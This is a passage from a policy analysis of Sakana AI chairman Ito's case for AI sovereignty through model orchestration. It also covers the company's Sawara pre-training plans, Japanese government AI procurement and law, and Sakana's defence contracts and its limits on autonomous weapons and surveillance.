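Ito's fourth step depends on suppliers failing independently. Suppose a country uses three providers and has a 10% chance each year of losing each one. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The chance of losing at least one is 27%, so the ability to switch would be useful fairly often.

If the danger is instead a single government's rule that covers all three providers, they fail together, and the chance of losing everything is close to 10%, about the same as with one provider. Adding a fourth or a tenth provider under the same government hardly helps. Adding one under a different government, with its own independent 10% risk, cuts the chance of losing everything to about 1%. A model on the country's own machines would remove most of the remaining risk, though it might be much weaker.

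Sakana AI overstated its case at launch when it promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". The June directive did not affect Fugu, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were not in its pool, but all three models that the company named came from the United States, and a broader directive could have covered them too. In fairness to Ito, orchestration helps in cases like this one, where Washington acted against one company's models and left its competitors' available. But having several American suppliers does not protect Japan from a general change in American policy.

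Switching also takes time. Sakana AI expects to take about two weeks to train and test an updated version of Fugu whenever a new frontier model comes out, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for only 19 days. Dropping a model is presumably faster than adding one, but a customer who needed a replacement as good as the lost model might have waited for most of the ban.

The illustration also shows why it matters that the essay barely mentions China. China is the most obvious source of strong models outside American control, and its developers lead in open-weight models. Sakana AI's Japanese-language model Namazu already builds on open-weight models from Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Faisal (2026), in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*. Nobody can recall a copy that already runs on a Japanese server, but the developer can stop releasing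 new models. The user also still has to work out what the model learned in training, so Ito's fifth step becomes more important. Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto, both of which he mentioned to JST, would suit his emphasis on allies better, though their models are weaker than those of the leading developers.

### Chips, adoption and a product to sell

Andrew Capistrano, a geopolitical risk consultant in Tokyo, agrees with much of this. In *Sovereign AI After Fugu*, published by the Institute of Geoeconomics the same month as the essay, he argues that Japan can gain influence by controlling the layer that connects models, without copying everything American or Chinese developers do. He warns middle powers against depending too heavily on either American frontier models or open systems centred on China, and thinks orchestration could give them more room between the two.

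But Capistrano also points out that orchestration leaves other dependencies in place. A country without advanced chips may struggle to run the best systems, and a company that loses access to a leading model may still lose performance. He recalls the 1980s, when Japan excelled at making semiconductors and the United States recovered through trade pressure, alliances and a new division of labour between chip designers and manufacturers. Japan's strength in one layer of the industry did not last when another layer became more important. A lead in orchestration could fade in the same way, for instance if the large developers build it into their own products.

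Ito gives only a partial answer in his essay. He says diversification is not enough and predicts competition over data centres and power grids, but his proposed remedies are evaluation, data and decision-making, none of which would help a country that could not get chips.

Orchestration also makes customers depend on a new supplier. Sakana AI does not tell them which models handle their requests, and it fixes the pools of models for Fugu Ultra and the cheaper Fugu Max. Users of standard Fugu can exclude particular models, and large customers can ask for their own arrangement. Even so, these limits are awkward for a company whose chairman wants governments to judge models for themselves and keep control of their data. Fugu is also not yet another option for the EU, because Sakana AI does not offer it there while it works on complying with European rules.

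Hiroshi Mikitani, founder of the Japanese internet group Rakuten, objects to the goal itself. Writing in the Taipei Times in January 2026, he called notions of "digital sovereignty" counterproductive and urged Japanese innovators to work with frontier companies from the United States and elsewhere. He was more worried about adoption, writing that only half of Japanese firms used generative AI, compared with more than 90% in the United States, China and Germany. Losing access to the best model would change very little for the Japanese firms that don't use generative AI.

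Mikitani wrote five months before the June directive, so he was not replying to Ito, and their positions are closer than their wording suggests. Ito also wants to work with American developers and doubts that a domestic substitute is the answer. They disagree about whether Japan can rely on that partnership, and the events of June 2026 support Ito. Mikitani's point about adoption still holds, because backup suppliers are of little use to companies that haven't started using AI. He also has a commercial interest, since Rakuten works with OpenAI and develops its own Japanese models.

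Ito's interest is more direct. The byline identified him as Sakana AI's chairman, but the essay did not mention that the company had just started selling what the essay recommends. Sakana AI used the same reasoning as the essay in its launch announcement for the product, Fugu, which it called a "resilient blueprint required for AI sovereignty". Fugu predates the crisis. When Sakana AI invited beta testers in April 2026, it already described Fugu as its flagship international commercial product and promoted it for its performance.

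This may explain what Ito chose to emphasise, though it doesn't make his argument wrong. A government worried about a cut-off could download several open-weight models and run them on its own machines, without paying anyone to route requests between them. Ito left out this option, though it is probably the cheapest protection.

### Sawara: a change of mind or another option?

On 26 October 2026, at a symposium in Tokyo, Sakana AI announced that it would begin pre-training its own models. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. Takuya Akiba, now the company's chief scientist, presented a series of language models provisionally named Sawara. The company plans to release a small model in spring 2027 and a larger one later. According to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026),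 building from scratch gives Sakana AI control over the training data and methods, and the small model is meant to run on customers' own premises. Ha told TechCrunch, as Faisal reports, that pre-training was the only thing Sakana AI lacked to become a "full-stack company".

At the symposium, Ha said Japan's AI sovereignty rests on three pillars: pre-training, to be able to build the technology from scratch; post-training, to fit models to Japanese values; and orchestration, to combine the company's models with the world's best. Ito was not among the listed speakers. Ha started from nearly the same premise as the essay, saying that foundation models lose value faster than almost any other financial asset in history. But he concluded that Japan should learn to build them with fewer resources, while Ito had concluded that countries should focus on access.

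On the narrow question, Sawara adds an option. It is a small model for factories and offices rather than a national ChatGPT, and in the illustration above it is the supplier that no foreign government can withdraw. When Sakana AI launched Fugu, it had already promised to add its own models to the pool. Sawara also fits what Ito told JST in 2025, because Japan would struggle to keep the ability to develop AI if its best-known laboratory never did the most demanding part of that work.

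However, it weakens the contrast in the essay's title. Ito warned that governments that back national champions risk solving the wrong problem, but by November his company was saying that its priority was to become Japan's national AI champion. Owning one modest model is among the more valuable options a country can have, so ownership deserved a place in his argument. Its value depends on what the model can do, and Sakana AI does not expect to release one before spring 2027. Until then, customers who want a fallback that nobody can switch off will have to use an open-weight model that someone else trained.

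## Government as first customer: Ito on policy, regulation and defence

Ito thinks a government helps its AI industry most by using AI itself. In the JST interview, he said an analysis of other countries' support packages shows this works better than subsidies, events or tax changes. He did not name the analysis. He expected government use to give developers real problems to work on. He also expected people who saw their government using AI to understand it better and feel assured about it.

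### Why a start-up wants a patient buyer

In his February 2025 video for METI, Ito said that deep tech companies, which build products on new science, need years to turn research into something that works, and that private customers are usually slow to appear. He therefore asked government and public services to be the first users and to support a technology from basic research through trials to deployment. Sakana AI was already doing this kind of work with banks and insurers. Ito suggested defence as one field where government procurement could sustain long-term research.

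Two other founders spoke at the same meeting and asked for different help. The head of Oishii Farm, which grows strawberries indoors, wanted public investments of about ¥10 billion each. The head of the battery maker TeraWatt wanted larger grants and help with the cost of product recalls. Both companies have to build factories before they can sell much. Sakana AI had no factories to build and no real business yet, so a demanding customer was probably worth more to it than another grant. Ito's claim is less convincing as a general rule, because a company pre-training a large model has to pay for computing power long before it has anything to sell.

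Sakana AI also received subsidies. Ito acknowledged METI's help with computing costs in the video, and MLex's *Japan's Sakana AI, Sumitomo, SCSK team up to expand AI use* (2026) identifies the programme as the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, or GENIAC. A METI official, 鶴岡 (2025), sets out its terms in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*. In the first round, from February to August 2024, start-ups received fixed-sum grants towards their cloud bills with two American providers, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Later terms covered two-thirds of a start-up's costs, allowed any provider and included data preparation.

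The first round gave more than 300 people experience of developing models, which government purchasing alone would not have done so quickly. But METI has moved towards Ito's position. It encouraged developers in the third round to run trials with users and set up prizes worth ¥780 million in total for AI applications. One prize is for AI that speeds up official examination work, with patent examination as the test case.

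### The Dutch visa example

Ito cited the Netherlands as a government that does this well, saying it uses AI to screen visa applications. He gave no details, so it isn't certain which system he meant, but the best-known one is a poor example. In April 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the foreign ministry had used an algorithm since 2015 to give short-stay visa applicants risk scores based partly on nationality, gender and age. Officials still made the decisions, but a high score led to a more intensive check. The ministry's data protection officer had warned about discrimination.

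The example does show that a government can be an early user. But it counts against Ito's second benefit, since a public that learns of a biased system is likely to trust government AI less. Visa applicants also can't switch to another provider, so a faulty system can run for years without losing users. Patent searches would be a safer place to start, because an examiner can check the results and a mistake does less harm.

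Ito did not mention bias or testing in the interview, but his 2026 essay called for independent evaluation. A government that buys early needs such evaluation even more than one that waits.

### Advice, regulation and risk

Ito also advises the Tokyo Metropolitan Government as one of seven members of its AI Strategy Council, which he joined in December 2024. When JST asked him about the role, he talked about making Japan "a technology superpower again" and contributing to the city's ecosystem, but made no specific proposal.

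In July 2026 Ito became a founding member of the AI for Good Global Commission, a UN-led group of about 40 leaders from government, industry and international organisations. Sakana AI said the members would lead discussions on trustworthiness, governance and the use of AI in society, but its announcement does not quote him. Two of Sakana AI's investors are also represented, Salesforce by Marc Benioff, a co-chair, and Nvidia by Jensen Huang, a member.

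Ito advises at city, national and international level, including as a member of Japan's Growth Strategy Council. There is no sign that he has misused these positions. But Sakana AI would benefit if a government took his advice to buy more AI, and officials should consider that when weighing the advice.

Japan's main AI law dates from 2025. By 鶴岡's summary, the government saw two problems: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people were anxious about it. The law works mostly through coordination:

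- The prime minister chairs an AI strategy headquarters that includes every cabinet minister.
- The government must draw up a basic plan for AI research, development and use.
- It can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice.
- Companies must cooperate with government measures.

The law sets no fines for companies that ignore the guidance, though criminal law and the rules for particular industries still apply. The cabinet adopted the first basic plan in December 2025. It calls for faster use of AI (including within government), stronger domestic development, leadership on governance and continued adaptation of society to AI. Ito had asked for something close to this, as had many others.

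Ito has said little in public about regulation or the risks of AI. He discussed neither topic in the METI video or the JST interview. The slides for his 2024 London lecture did not specify what his new "social contract" between innovation and security should contain. His 2026 essay covers how governments should choose models, but not what developers should have to do before releasing one or whether Japan's light law is enough.

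Japan set up its AI Safety Institute, the kind of body Ito wants to judge models, in February 2024. According to 鶴岡, the institute was still building its ability to judge them in October 2025.

Sakana AI has said more about risk than Ito has. On 20 November 2026 the company launched a Security Research Group, separate from its commercial business, to study cyber-defence and "the security and safety of AI itself" (Sakana AI, 2026). The group begins by arguing that AI now finds software flaws faster than organisations can fix them, so developers should stop introducing the same common weaknesses. This concern is sensible but fairly narrow compared with the risks that frontier developers discuss, such as losing control of very capable systems.

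### The first defence work

Ito told METI in February 2025 that Sakana AI was making very strong efforts in defence. A month later the company described itself, probably more accurately, as "a new entrant into the defense sector".

It used those words about the US–Japan Global Innovation Challenge 2025. The organisers were the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, and the Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA), which handles procurement and research for Japan's Ministry of Defense. According to Sakana AI (2025), 60 companies had a month to propose ways to detect biological threats or counter disinformation. The judges chose six finalists for each theme, and Sakana AI was the only company to reach both finals.

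For biological threats, Sakana AI proposed forecasting outbreaks with a model trained on data collected over time and a simulation of how people move around a city. For disinformation, it built a detector that estimates whether an image came from an AI generator and explains why. Of the three awards, it won the Innovative Spirit Award but neither of the two category awards. The company said the detector was highly accurate but gave no figures, so the award is better evidence of officials' interest than of a working product.

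Ha argued for this work on security grounds at a news conference in Tokyo on 13 May 2025. According to The Japan Times, he said that AI services could become "a bargaining chip for countries" as American foreign policy turned inward, and that Japan needed its own know-how, especially in defence and cyber-security. Three months earlier, Ito had made an industrial argument to METI, that defence contracts could sustain long-term research. The two arguments can lead to different purchases, because a ministry worried about American leverage should buy what it could least do without, while one trying to build up an industry might buy whatever would teach its suppliers most.

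By November 2025 the company was working on drones. Motoki Sato, who runs its defence business, presented the approach at an ATLA symposium in *防衛分野における最先端AIの活用* (2025). Engineers usually have to train a separate model for each task and each type of drone. Sakana AI uses a general foundation model instead:

1. A user writes the mission in ordinary language.
2. The model receives the mission along with the drone's camera images and sensor readings.
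3. It works out what it is seeing and chooses the next step.
4. It issues a command, such as to move forward or take a photograph, and the drone carries it out.

The mission in an indoor demonstration was to find a tank, observe it from as close as possible, look for others and land. Sato also promoted small models that run on the device and keep working without a communications link.

### The contracts

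Sakana AI announced its ATLA research contract on 13 March 2026. Bell reports in *Japan's ATLA promotes open innovation on defence-related AI* that the company is to develop a system that combines images, sound and other data from land, sea and air, and speeds up decisions such as where to send resources. It is also to build a small model that can interpret images on drones and portable terminals, so that they can quickly report what they find. The aim is to improve the command and control system of the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), Japan's military.

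The programme behind this has a different purpose from the patient procurement Ito asked for, despite the resemblance. *実証型ブレークスルー研究の進捗について* (2025), an ATLA presentation, describes the programme as combining existing civilian technologies to create new military capabilities as early as possible. That suits a company with research ready to adapt, but it won't necessarily fund years of basic work. ATLA also gave Fujitsu a two-year contract for a group of AI agents to help commanders decide faster, so Sakana AI has a much larger competitor for a similar task. Having both companies is sensible for the ministry, and Ito's argument about options supports it.

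The second contract is a pilot for the Ministry of Defense on all-source analysis, in which analysts combine many kinds of intelligence to reach a judgement. Sakana AI says it is studying and demonstrating the AI functions this work needs. SamSearch, a company that tracks government contracts, dates the award to August 2026, though its best evidence is a social media post.

Sakana AI has not published results from either contract. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but it is hard to reconcile with the openness Ito described to JST. At the METI meeting, the company's representative had said that Sakana AI generally publishes its basic research but might hold back some work for industry. Defence work will probably lead it to hold back much more. The secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether supplying the government has improved the technology.

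### 1.1 million posts

The best public evidence of what Sakana AI can do for intelligence analysts is a study of Chinese criticism of Japan on social media, published by the Yomiuri Shimbun in March 2026. The newspaper was a partner in the study rather than an ordinary client. The dispute began on 7 November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi answered a question in parliament about a "survival-threatening situation", the legal category that lets Japan use force when an attack on a close partner endangers its own survival.

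Sakana AI (2026) says its system analysed 1.1 million posts, using three different language models to identify narratives, meaning the underlying claims that posts promote. For example, the system linked a demand that Takaichi retract an "erroneous" statement to a narrative about interference over Taiwan. A search for the word "Taiwan" would have missed that post. The system then grouped the narratives, mapped how they spread and generated many hypotheses, with supporting data, that human analysts could question and narrow down.

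One hypothesis was that China worked out a unified strategy after Takaichi's answer and only then began criticising Japan on a large scale. The Yomiuri checked this with government officials on both sides and with outside experts, and found support for it.

Much of the finding depended on the newspaper's reporting, because posts can show that a campaign grew after a delay but not what officials were doing in the meantime. The company has not said how many of the other hypotheses were wrong. If a system produces hundreds of hypotheses and people confirm one, it may still save analysts a lot of time, but only if checking the wrong ones doesn't take longer than the old methods did.

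The company showed this work to policy specialists before the Yomiuri published it. At a meeting of the Nakasone Peace Institute in December 2025, company analyst Junya Ishii presented an early version, along with a tool that flagged claims in a Chinese foreign ministry statement as incorrect. The tool also flagged foreign reports that Japan had declared it would defend Taiwan.

### The command system

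A much larger order may follow. In August 2026, Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System* (2026) reported that the government was considering putting Japanese AI at the core of the SDF's command and control system and linking it to American AI. Sakana AI's system was a candidate, and the government expected to include the policy in security documents due by the end of the year. Jiji's later *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit* (2026) reported that by the end of November the Defense Ministry was planning to adopt Japanese AI, but Sakana AI was still only one of the candidates.

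Sakana AI hopes to win orders for command systems and drones through a new subsidiary, Sakana Defense, which Ito heads, with Sato as chief operating officer. In a job advertisement, *Technical Editor (Defense and Intelligence)*, the company seeks writers who can connect its technology to government agencies' budget requests and policy planning. Established defence contractors do the same, and officials need to know what is available. But this means Sakana AI is trying to shape what its customer asks for, and the ministry will need people who can judge whether it needs what the company proposes.

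So far the government has been more a research sponsor than a first user. An order for the command system would be a proper test of Ito's idea, because commanders would depend on the product every day and could compare it with what they had before.

### What the company will not build

Sakana AI's defence policy excludes mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic refused to allow the same two uses in its contracts with the US Department of Defense in early 2026. The policy covers present and future subsidiaries in Japan and abroad. The company says it enforces the ban on autonomous lethal force through technical design and contract terms.

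For everything else, Sakana AI relies on Japanese law, saying it doesn't need to "reinvent the wheel". It cites the renunciation of war in Article 9 of the constitution, the principle that Japan uses only the minimum force needed for self-defence, and the government's screening of defence exports. A good argument for this is that an elected parliament has more right than a start-up to decide what the military may do, and that a supplier that can veto missions would be a risk to the country that depends on it.

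The drawback is that the company's limits change whenever the law does. Sakana AI says that security legislation from 2015 wrote the defence-only principle into law. The same legislation widened the circumstances in which Japan may fight by creating the "survival-threatening situation". If parliament widened them again, the policy would allow Sakana AI to support the new missions without any further decision.

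The company also cites the SDF's record of restraint. Every year since 2017, the SDF has protected equipment belonging to the US and other partners without hurting anyone with its weapons. But the law has little to restrain in a peacetime escort mission with no attack, so this record is weak evidence of what would happen in a war.

Export rules are easier to change, because the three principles that Sakana AI cites are government policy, which the cabinet can revise without a vote in parliament. The cabinet adopted them in 2014 to replace a near-total ban and loosened them in 2023 and 2024, and the coalition formed in October 2025 agreed to loosen them further. In October 2026 the Japanese drone maker Terra Drone delivered interceptor drones to Ukraine's defence ministry through a local subsidiary, as News On Japan reported in *Japan's Terra Drone Supplies Weapons to Ukraine as Russia Warns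 of Retaliation*. Sakana AI's policy commits the company to following the export rules in force at the time, but doesn't indicate whether it would make a similar sale if they allowed it.

The two exclusions would still apply if the law changed, but much military AI falls just outside them. The US military says Palantir's Maven system has cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from hours to minutes, according to Jiji Press. If software finds the target and recommends the attack, and an officer approves it within seconds, a human is still involved, so the exclusion does not apply. Sakana AI's demonstration drone only observed the tank, but finding and tracking a target is also the first step in attacking it.

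Drones that lose contact with their operators are a harder case. In August 2026 ATLA invited start-ups to propose AI for drones that will fly with Japan's next fighter. The drones must judge a situation and act appropriately when instructions stop arriving, and explain their reasons to the pilot. Nobody could approve an attack while contact was lost, so under Sakana AI's policy its software could not attack unless a human had already chosen the target. The policy leaves open whether approval given before take-off would count.

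The surveillance exclusion is just as loose, because the policy does not define "mass" or "domestic". The Yomiuri study examined criticism from abroad, but the same software can analyse Japanese posts. One of Sato's slides listed narratives the system might find after a disaster, including the complaint that the authorities had responded too slowly and abandoned people at the scene. A government could use that information to send help faster or to keep track of its critics.
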